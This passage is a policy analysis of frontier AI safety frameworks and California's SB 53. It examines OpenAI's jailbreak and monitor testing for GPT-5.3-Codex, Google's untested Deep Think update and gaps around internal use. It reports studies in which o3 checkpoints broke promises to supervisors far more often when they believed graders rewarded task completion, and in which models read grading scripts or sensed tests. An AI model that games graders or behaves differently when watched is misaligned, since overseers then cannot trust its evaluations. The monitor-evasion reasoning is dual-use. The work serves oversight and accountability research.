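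A developer can still set a cruder pass mark without solving that problem. For example, it could require that a team of experts with a specified level of skill fail to find a reliable jailbreak in 200 hours. The number might be wrong, but outsiders could argue about it, and the company could not quietly lower it after seeing the results.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning that it might remove existing obstacles to cyberattacks at scale. To assess the risk, OpenAI used three hacking benchmarks, each with a threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI did not regard this as proof that the model was at the High level, but it could no longer rule that out, so it applied the stronger safeguards.

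It also named the threat with some care. The safeguards were meant to prevent sustained, well-organised campaigns, as distinct from everyday phishing and opportunistic crime. They had four main parts:

- training that makes the model refuse harmful requests;
- an automatic monitor that reads prompts and responses and can block them;
- penalties for accounts that build up a record of risky use;
- identity checks for people who often need the riskier abilities for legitimate security work.

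Most of the published attack results concern the monitor's main component, a reasoning model that judges whether content is dangerous. OpenAI reports these findings:

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard examples, user prompts | Labelled by experts | Monitor caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts |
| Hard examples, model responses | Labelled by experts | Monitor caught 88.8% of dangerous responses |
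| Search for universal jailbreaks | 1,375 hours | 21 submissions: 6 complete, 14 partial |
| Search for content the monitor misses | 2,151 hours | 279 reports, 132 confirmed misses |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 10 hours | 1 universal jailbreak |

The first two rows show recall, the share of dangerous items that the monitor catches. OpenAI deliberately made this test hard by including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases that experts might argue over, so recall on ordinary traffic is probably higher. The company accepted many false alarms to catch more dangerous items. Only 24.1 percent of the responses the monitor flagged in this test were dangerous.

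A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. Testers received six requests that an unprotected model would have answered with prohibited material. A complete universal jailbreak consistently produced such material for all six, and a partial one did so for at least four. The testers found one complete jailbreak for roughly every 230 hours of work, but OpenAI observed that the more skilled groups succeeded sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. A pass mark in hours would therefore mean little unless it also specified how skilled the testers must be.

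The 132 confirmed misses make up 47 percent of the reports, but this is not the monitor's failure rate, because testers reported only cases where they believed it had failed. Two experts had to agree before a report counted. People looking for gaps found one about every 16 hours.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested GPT-5.3-Codex itself with the monitor switched on. Its jailbreak succeeded on 77.8 percent of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts allowed for each. (The monitor's recall on prompts is the same figure by coincidence.) OpenAI's own two campaigns had used earlier models and an earlier version of the rules on what to block. OpenAI thought the newer model would probably not change the results much.

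### What the two filters catch together

The monitor has two stages. A fast classifier first flags content that concerns cybersecurity, and the reasoning model then rates how dangerous the flagged content is. The monitor therefore misses a dangerous response if either stage misclassifies it.

OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90 percent of cybersecurity content. The second stage caught 88.8 percent of dangerous responses in the hard test. If the errors of the two stages are independent, the share they catch together is

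0.90 × 0.888 = 0.799

or about 80 percent, which leaves one dangerous response in five. The same calculation for prompts gives 0.90 × 0.778 = 0.70.

Two points suggest that the monitor does better than 80 percent on everyday misuse. OpenAI measured the first stage on a sample that resembled ordinary traffic, but the second on examples it had chosen for their difficulty. Dangerous requests may also be easier to recognise as cybersecurity than an average question on the subject.

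The errors may not be independent either. The pair could catch as many as 88.8 percent of items if the second stage also misses the items that the first misses, because fewer then slip through in total, but only 78.8 percent if each stage misses entirely different items.

Attackers have the opposite effect on the figure. An average over fixed examples is a poor guide to how well the monitor catches people who learn from their failures. Someone who finds a request that passes both stages can keep using the same approach, so the monitor's average recall no longer applies to them.

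### Tests without a published pass mark

OpenAI concluded that the universal jailbreaks "are not blocking and will be remediated", citing the nature of the jailbreaks and the depth of the other safeguards. It also wrote that the monitor "still requires iterative hardening" and that it would patch the gaps over time.

OpenAI checked the model's safeguards before releasing it. It paid for more than 3,500 hours of attacks, gave a government institute access, and published embarrassing numbers that SB 53 does not clearly require. But OpenAI does not say in the card which result would have stopped the release. Six complete jailbreaks did not stop it, and a reader cannot tell whether 12 would have, or whether a recall of 60 percent would have been too low. The 90 percent figure for the first stage comes closest to a pass mark, but OpenAI used it to set the classifier's sensitivity and did not explain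 why 90 was enough.

OpenAI had promised in its framework an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and the internal Safeguards Report may contain one. The card is a public summary of that report, which OpenAI says includes details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a jailbreak, but a weaker one for withholding a threshold. Publishing a threshold such as "no more than two complete universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours" would give attackers little help, and it would let customers, regulators and the independent auditors that Illinois will require check the company's decision against its own standard.

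OpenAI's failure to publish a threshold also doesn't fit neatly under obviousness. Its drafters had thought of thresholds and written them into the framework. They did not commit the company to disclosing them, and the public record does not reveal whether they overlooked the point or preferred to keep their discretion. (The card also concedes an ambiguity in the framework about safeguards against misalignment, a separate dispute.)

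### OpenAI's case for releasing the model

OpenAI accepts that no safeguard is perfect and relies on several layers. In the card, it gives three main reasons for considering the risk from undiscovered jailbreaks sufficiently small: finding one takes considerable effort, a user who succeeds still faces monitoring and account penalties, and the company expects to hear about publicly known jailbreaks through its reward scheme for outside researchers and to fix them quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, still describes its approach as "defense in depth".

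Layering safeguards helps in principle because, when any one layer can stop an attack, the attacker has to beat them all. Two such layers, if independent and with the same 90 and 88.8 percent recall as before, would let through only 0.10 × 0.112 = 0.011 of attacks, or about 1 percent. The campaigns that OpenAI fears also need many harmful responses, which gives the monitor more than one chance to catch them. If it missed each response with an independent probability of one in five, it would miss five in a row about once in 3,000 tries.

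Both calculations assume independence, and a universal jailbreak undermines that assumption because an approach that worked on one request is likely to work on the next. Bengio and colleagues endorse layered defence as a way to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails, but they also cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several layers at once.

Some of OpenAI's layers also depend on one another. Account reviews of Codex sessions begin when the reasoning monitor flags something, so a jailbreak that gets past the monitor may also prevent a review. The dependence is only partial, because OpenAI also uses other signals and the monitor will probably flag some of the attempts if an attacker needs 200. False alarms also link the layers. OpenAI acknowledges that they cause a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem that can delay the detection of truly malicious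 users.

The most useful evidence would be a test of the whole system that measured how often a skilled attacker with a working jailbreak completes a realistic campaign before OpenAI suspends the account. The card reports tests of the model's training and the monitor, and attacks on a model with the monitor in place, but gives no figure for how well account enforcement works. The layers may well have made the release reasonable, but the argument depends on their combined strength, and the published evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for some of the individual layers.

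### Results with and without safeguards

To judge a safeguard, people need to know what the model could do without it. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish test results for each model both with and without safeguards. The tests without safeguards show what the model could do for someone who defeats its protections or steals its weights, while the tests with safeguards show how hard it is to get that help through the product. If a company publishes only the results with safeguards, a model may look safe merely because it is not very capable, and readers can't tell whether the same protections would hold for a more capable successor.

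They illustrated this with four older models. To estimate ability, they asked multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry that were mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but o1 complied with fewer than 15 percent of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with 50 percent. A report on ability alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

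Bowen and colleagues call their risk thresholds purely illustrative, and they lacked access to versions of the models without safeguards. Their compliance test also used direct requests, which many safeguards handle well. The critic of OpenAI's framework raises the same problem with the company's earlier policy, which relied on rerunning dangerous capability tests after adding safeguards. The critic writes that safeguards usually work "if you just ask the question", so a good score is weak evidence that they would stop a determined attacker. Bowen and colleagues agree that reports must cover resistance to attack.

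In 2025 they found that most companies reported test results either with safeguards or without them, but not both. Anthropic had published tests of versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but no results with safeguards. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, but none for a version that rarely refused. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

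By that standard the GPT-5.3-Codex card is good, because it covers both the model's hacking ability and attacks on its safeguards. OpenAI also says that it counts a refusal as a correct answer when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is sensible because a model then cannot seem harmless just by refusing.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Astra, a later OpenAI model, was the company's first at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which is above High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, improves on the February card. It reports jailbreak tests of the bare model separately from the production safeguards and explains that these tests measure only one layer of protection. It also gives 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how much a score might reflect chance. An automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training wrote half of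 the fixed test prompts, so a high score is less likely to mean that the model had just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

In another test, attackers could adapt over several turns, and OpenAI counted the defence as successful only if it held against every attempt within a given budget. This criterion is closer to the real problem, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. OpenAI also retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which is the sixth step of verification.

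OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the release, reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. According to the system card, OpenAI's attack programs generated the fixed test prompts by trying to break past models, so older models were bound to do badly on them. Astra's own training also failed to stop about one request in twelve, before any filter was applied.

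In the post, OpenAI again judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk without stating what refusal rate would have been too low. This time it acted on its doubts, delaying parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

OpenAI has begun to decide some consequences in advance for its internal work. It introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it. In August, OpenAI also described a rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the on-call teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An outsider with access to the logs could check whether staff had followed this rule.

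The same post promised a revision of the voluntary framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, goes further, arguing that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to codify these practices. The proposal concerns training, but the unanswered question of how many successful attacks are too many arose when GPT-5.3-Codex was released.

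## Do the rules require testing the model that is actually used?

A safety test measures one version of a model under conditions the testers chose. The developer then relies on the result to make decisions about the model that customers or staff will use, with whatever tools, time and persistence they bring to it. Relying on the result this way depends on four assumptions.

1. **The tested version is the one people will use.** Suppose a developer tests a model in May, trains it further in June and releases it in July. If the June training doubled the model's skill at hacking, the May score is reassuring and wrong.
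2. **The test brings out the model's full ability.** Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 2 percent of attempts. Testers who let it try once will probably record a failure. An attacker who lets it try 50 times has a 1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64 chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.
3. **The test comes before the exposure.** Results that arrive three weeks after release may be accurate, but by then anyone could have misused the model.
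4. **The model behaves in use as it does under test.** If a model can recognise a test and behaves well only then, a good score reveals little about its conduct elsewhere.

Drafters could secure the first three with a few plain sentences. The fourth is partly an unsolved technical problem, because developers cannot yet guarantee that a capable model won't recognise when it is being tested.

### Google's Deep Think update

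On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models spend longer reasoning before they answer. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access that day. The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, released three months earlier, had scored 31.1 percent. On problems from the 2025 International Math Olympiad, the score rose from 14.3 to 81.5 percent. Google DeepMind's technical document for the update, *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), covers reasoning, mathematics, coding and science but contains no safety results.

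In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which was in force at the time, Google DeepMind promised a further risk assessment for any later version of a model with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

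Google's documents gave the first answer some support. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) called Deep Think "an optional setting", and turning on a setting does not create a new model version. But a week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the new Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and that customers had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

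Google's own pages support the inference. *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the launch post, describes the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's results. *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, a product page, now lists the 84.6 percent score under that name. The scores are also consistent with the inference. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the chief executive's announcement that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1 percent on the same puzzles. The change of model therefore accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points gained, and the Deep Think setting for about 7.5.

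Mowshowitz reports that Google corrected its first statement and then held that the improvement did not trigger the framework, but that the company had run extra tests anyway. It is hard to see how a score could nearly triple without a "material increase in performance". Google's best argument is that the framework's stated reason for retesting is to catch changes in risk, and skill at puzzles may not make a model more dangerous.

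The tests partly support this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation, focused on Deep Think mode, in which the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels (its term for capability thresholds). In cybersecurity, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once testers accounted for the cost of computation. On a set of AI research tasks, though, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 is roughly the human reference.

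So the update was probably safe to release, but outsiders had no published evidence of that for a week. The card also gives no dates for the tests, so a reader can't tell whether Google finished them before 12 February.

Google had handled earlier versions of Deep Think more carefully. It published a separate safety document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), when it released the mode in August 2025. When Gemini 3 came out that November, safety testers got Deep Think before subscribers did, according to Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Staff evidently thought the mode deserved its own checks. But the framework did not mention modes, so Google could stop these checks without clearly breaching it.

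### How hard the testers have to try

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google while people still believed that only the setting had changed. In Mowshowitz's quotation, he blamed frameworks written around 2023, before developers could improve a model's answers so much by letting it compute for longer. Anyone willing to build the software and pay for the computing, he argued, could already get more out of Gemini 3 Pro than Deep Think offered. Brown proposed measuring what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing on a problem. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, releasing Deep Think would have changed little.

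Mowshowitz answered that Google should have run a test in either case. If outsiders could match Deep Think with their own software, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such software in November. If they could not, Deep Think gave them something new, and Google should have tested it in February. He added that working out how to spend $1,000 usefully is a large part of the difficulty, so a product that does this for the customer makes a malicious user more capable.

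Seven of the twelve frameworks METR compared contain a promise about elicitation. OpenAI's is among the most exact, committing the company to testing with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model plan and use tools). The EU Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and lists the amount of computing power among the things to adjust.

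Version 3.0 of Google's framework mentioned "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations". Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), was published two months after the Deep Think update and adds "inference compute", the computing a model uses while it answers. It is unclear whether the dispute prompted the change, but the addition states something specialists had taken for granted.

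None of these passages sets a budget. Two teams could follow Google's text while one spent $10 per task and the other $10,000, and they might reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A required minimum spend per task, published with the results, would be verifiable.

### When a changed model needs a new test

Developers update models constantly, and a full assessment after every small change would be wasteful, so each text needs a trigger for retesting. The table lists the main triggers. METR's comparison is the source for the company texts other than Google's.

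| Text | What triggers a new assessment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | Test performance equivalent to four times the effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements | The six months |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | The three months |
| Amazon | A major update that "could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities" | Little |
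| OpenAI, voluntary framework | For minor updates, "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | Little |
| Google, version 3.0 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Public benchmark scores |
| Google, version 3.1 | The same, if Google also believes the increase could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable | Little |
| EU Code | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | The AI Office can ask for the grounds |
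| SB 53 | Whatever the developer defines as a substantial modification | Whether the developer followed its own definition |

In version 3.0 of its policy, Google said it would retest a model after a jump in ability because the jump might undermine the company's reasons for accepting the model's risks. Version 3.1 turned that explanation into a second condition, so a large improvement now triggers a full assessment only if Google believes the improvement could undermine those reasons. Critics could cite the jump from 31.1 to 84.6 percent to argue that the old wording required a retest, but under the new wording they would also have to show what Google believed.

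The new condition has a sensible purpose, since a model that becomes much better at poetry does not need a new biological weapons test. It resembles the EU Code's wording and is stricter in one respect, because Google must retest if the increase "could" undermine its case, while the Code's trigger is that something has done so. But the Code's standard is "reasonable grounds", which a regulator can apply from outside, unlike Google's "we believe". Someone drafted the second condition and Google adopted it, so this gap can't be explained by drafters finding the point too obvious to state.

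Version 3.1 also counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", so it could well count as a later version of that model. If it does, a full assessment before release would not be automatic.

In return, Google promises a lighter check of "various checkpoints", or saved versions, after each round of later training, to see whether abilities have grown enough to matter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the revision an improvement overall but says the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

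### Releases without a safety report

Two disputes in spring 2025 were about the words "experimental" and "frontier". On 25 March Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free. The campaign group PauseAI's timeline, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, notes that it was arguably the most capable model any company had released. Google released it without a model card, and on 3 April its head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release experimental. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had evaluated the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming".

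Google published a six-page model card three weeks after releasing the model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes an August letter to the company in which a group of British lawmakers called the delay "a failure to honour" what Google had promised at the Seoul summit. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after the release.

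If Google did test the model before release, its safety decision may have been sound, and only the report was late. Critics read Google's pledge to report on a model's abilities as a pledge to do so at release. The pledge set no deadline, probably because its drafters thought the timing was too obvious to mention.

SB 53 supplies the missing deadline by requiring a large developer to publish its summary "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, the Act defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software. A free public preview would probably meet that definition, whatever the company called it.

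In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's voluntary framework, adopted that same month, covers "every frontier model" that it plans to release, so when OpenAI decides whether a model is frontier, it also decides whether the framework's main route to testing applies. Outsiders need test results, which a system card would normally contain, to know whether a model adds new risk, even if there is a reasonable case for skipping a long report when it adds none. SB 53 does not let the company choose the classification, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

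### Why internal use falls between the definitions

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, which does not include its own staff. A company can therefore use a new model internally for months before it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments.

The Act has separate rules for internal use, which require a description in the framework and a regular confidential summary to the state. These rules do not require an assessment before staff start using the model. Suppose a developer gives a new model to its engineers on 5 January and sends its summary on 31 March. The model could write code and run experiments inside the company for 12 weeks before the state received anything about it.

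According to the committee's analysis, the bill's authors removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements to address opposition. The analysis does not mention any earlier requirement to test before internal use, so the bill may lack one for a different reason.

Google's framework could allow a model to start high-risk work inside the company before anyone has fully tested whether that work needs approval. Version 3.1 defines high-risk internal deployment as use by Google's employees that could enable severe harm, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. If a model has reached a capability threshold for AI research or for undermining human control, an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before such use begins. But Google promises a full assessment of whether the model has reached that threshold only before the first external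 release.

The lighter checks during development reduce this problem. For AI research, Google may also use evidence of how fast its own work is going. A promise to complete the full assessment before any high-risk internal use would close the gap. OpenAI's newer requirement that models pass alignment tests before staff can use them suggests at least some tests can be done that early.

### Models that behave differently under test

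Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour that an automated grader scores highly, so it can teach a model to recognise tests and respond to them differently. The trained model might do what its developers want, or it might do whatever it predicts a grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing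 the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse.

The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They ran each condition about 300 times and counted the broken promises.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
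|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A tester who evaluated the later version while it believed that graders reward honesty would find that it broke its promise 9 percent of the time. That rate would rise to 87 percent if the model came to believe that graders cared only about results.

The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training because a statement in the prompt can reveal that the model is being tested. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 read a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's side. They also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified whom each one was meant to please. Separately, they measured preferences on harmless matters of coding style,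 such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 evaluations. Preference for the grader's side also rose there during training.

OpenAI does not sell the versions of o3 used in the experiment, and safety training might have changed the results. Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The invented documents also seem to have made the models more honest overall, so the differences between rates are more informative than the rates themselves. The experiment shows that ordinary training for ability can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks graders want, but not how often released models behave this way.

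Other evidence comes from models closer to those released. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schoen and others in which saved versions of o3 often searched for and read the script that would grade them. They also cite Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Google's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. These challenges tested whether it could notice its own circumstances, including how often humans check on it. It did less well on other challenges and stayed below Google's alert threshold. Google's tests measured an ability, and a model that can recognise its situation will not necessarily behave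 worse when it thinks nobody is checking.

Few of the rules address this assumption. The EU Code, as METR quotes it, tells signatories to minimise "the risk of model deception during model evaluations" and gives sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) as an example. The elicitation promises METR quotes from the seven companies don't mention the problem. Google's version 3.1 adds a threshold for stealth and awareness of circumstances, and a model that reaches it gets periodic assessments of whether it might undermine human control. The framework does not specify how far Google would discount that model's results on other tests.

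Developers may not be able to build a test that no model could recognise, even if a law demanded one. But a law could require them to measure how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and to publish that difference beside the model's score.

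## Why were these assumptions left out?

Drafters may leave a requirement out of a rule because it seems too obvious to write down. Researchers have shown that experts often omit what seems obvious to them when they teach or explain, but this research covered students, surgeons and physicists rather than people drafting safety policies. Some of the gaps may have another cause. An earlier version of California's SB 53 contained several of the missing requirements, and the legislature removed them.

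### How knowledge distorts judgment

People who know something find it hard to predict what others, who don't know it, will think. Economists and psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured it with money at stake. They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Other students received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. To do this well, they had to ignore what they knew. The researchers scored how far each guess had drifted towards the true figure:

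bias = (guess − uninformed prediction) ÷ (actual earnings − uninformed prediction)

If the first group predicted $3.00 and the company earned $4.00, a guess of $3.40 scores 0.4. A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 1 means the student guessed as if everyone knew the answer.

When students knew the answer, their guesses of what uninformed people had predicted were too close to it. This happened among 32 students who worked alone, even though they were paid for accuracy, and the 13 of them who were told the actual prediction after each guess did no better than the rest. The bias was about half as large in two groups of nine students who traded assets whose value depended on the uninformed prediction. The less biased traders were slightly more active, which may have corrected the others.

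Camerer and colleagues infer from their experiment that experts overestimate how much of their expertise others share, and so see less need to explain it. The experiment did not involve explaining anything.

Pamela Hinds found a similar error with a practical skill, according to a summary by the training company OpenSesame. Experts underestimated how long beginners would need to learn simple mobile phone tasks, such as saving a voicemail, and greater expertise made the error larger.

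### Skills that experts cannot fully describe

Surgeons leave out much of what they know even when their job is to teach it. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) found that three surgeons teaching colonoscopy described 26 to 50 percent of the steps in the procedure and 25 to 43 percent of the decisions the operator has to make.

In a later study from the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck. They then questioned the experts using cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for drawing out the knowledge behind a skilled task. While teaching, the experts had left out 51 percent of the actions, 71 percent of the clinical knowledge and 73 percent of the decisions.

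The usual explanation for why experts leave out steps is that practice has made the skill automatic, so they no longer notice each one. Finding a step too obvious to mention is different, because the expert is still aware of it. Any AI specialist would agree at once that a filter ought to work, whereas a surgeon may need a careful interview to recall a decision.

Some knowledge is harder still to put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. The teams that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. They relied on tacit knowledge, which people can use without being able to state fully.

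Elicitation probably depends on tacit knowledge too. A skilled tester learns from experience which tools to give a model and when a failure means the test was badly set up. A framework can require a minimum budget for testing, but no written rule would give a novice that skill.

Experts may not realise how incomplete their explanations are. *The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016) found that expertise led people to overestimate how well they could explain things, and that they discovered the gaps only when they tried to explain in full. A drafting team could look for such gaps by writing out every step between a test result and a release decision before shortening the text for publication.

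### From individual experts to drafting committees

These findings make it plausible that experts leave gaps in policies, but they can't show how often. The surgical studies had only three teachers each, and a surgeon who talks while demonstrating an operation has much less time to notice an omission than a company that revises a document for months with lawyers.

A group may also correct its members. In the trading experiment, less biased people had some influence on the rest. Someone from outside the field could do the same for a drafting committee by asking what "adequate" means. But the regimes CSIS compared shared many advisers, so their drafting committees may have had few outsiders.

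Most legislators are not AI specialists, so they are less likely than specialists to find a technical requirement too obvious to mention. But if they model a law on a company's framework, they can still copy its omissions.

The surgeons had no reason to withhold a step from their students, but a company can gain from leaving out a promise that California could fine it for breaking. Readers can't tell from the policy's text alone whether the drafter forgot the promise or chose not to make it.

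### What the legislature removed from SB 53

California's record shows some of these choices. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, includes a draft with amendments that the bill's author had accepted. In its September analysis, the committee listed how the bill had since become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the two versions.

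| Subject | July draft | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Describe each topic "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Safeguards | How the developer assesses their effectiveness | How it reviews their adequacy and uses third parties to assess their effectiveness |
| Repeatable tests | How far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Nothing |
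| Release decision | Publish the reasoning, the process and the limits of the assessments | No such duty |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summary to the state |
| Stolen model weights | A reportable incident in every case | Reportable only if death or injury results |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The opponents' letters explain much of this. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the required disclosures "far too specific". They asked the legislature to let companies rely on existing model cards and provide only a high-level summary of their evaluations and any third-party involvement. The September bill came close to that request, and the groups thanked its author for changing "the level of detail required", though they still opposed the bill unless it changed further.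 *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

The opponents also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the September bill gave them none.

The July draft reserved its maximum fine of $10 million for a company that knowingly broke the law more than once in ways that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first violation of that kind carried at most $1 million. An accidental violation that endangered nobody, such as a late report, carried at most $10,000, and the company had 30 days to fix a first one. The September bill replaced these levels with a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. This cut the maximum fine for the worst repeat offences to a tenth of what it had been, but raised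 the maximum for a harmless late report a hundredfold. The trade groups also complained about that increase.

The loss of the audit matters most for unstated assumptions. The July draft required auditors to check whether a company had substantially followed its own protocol (the draft's name for a framework) and to record any passage too unclear to judge compliance. If a company had promised "appropriate" testing, an auditor could have reported that nobody could check the promise. The drafters had foreseen vague wording and designed a way to find it, so the gap left by deleting the audit was not an oversight.

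The requirement to explain how a company assesses its safeguards disappeared less visibly. The committee's September list mentions only "simplifying disclosure requirements". Elsewhere in the same analysis, a sentence identical to one from July still said that a framework must disclose how the developer evaluates the effectiveness of its safeguards. Staff may have copied it without noticing the change, or they may have thought that reviewing "adequacy" covered the point. A legislator who read only the staff's explanation could have believed the requirement was still there.

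Legislators had little time to notice the missing assumptions. The amended text was dated 5 September, and the Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September (California Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2025). The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

### Flexibility and unsolved problems

Opponents argued that publishing a method should not oblige a company to keep using it if a better one came along. They also worried that detail would help attackers, and compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. They did not argue that checking safeguards was a bad idea.

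Supporters of the bill also wanted flexibility and favored leaving out technical standards. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, praised it for requiring transparency instead of prescribing such standards. Anthropic, which supported the September version, contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the vetoed SB 1047.

Flexibility is a strong argument against rules that fix a method, since a law that named one hacking benchmark in 2025 might be useless by now. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a company to test each safeguard by some method and publish the result, because the company could still switch to a better test. The July draft already allowed a company to change its protocol if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Security is a better reason for withholding particular details, and both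 versions of the bill allowed companies to redact them.

Other requirements are hard to write because the science or the institutions are not ready. When California's expert group consulted the public, commenters pointed out that AI evaluation lacked agreed standards and experienced third-party evaluators. In July, the committee acted on this concern by postponing the audit until 2030 to give the auditing industry four years to develop. It also argued that government should encourage a market for audits if economic forces did not create one.

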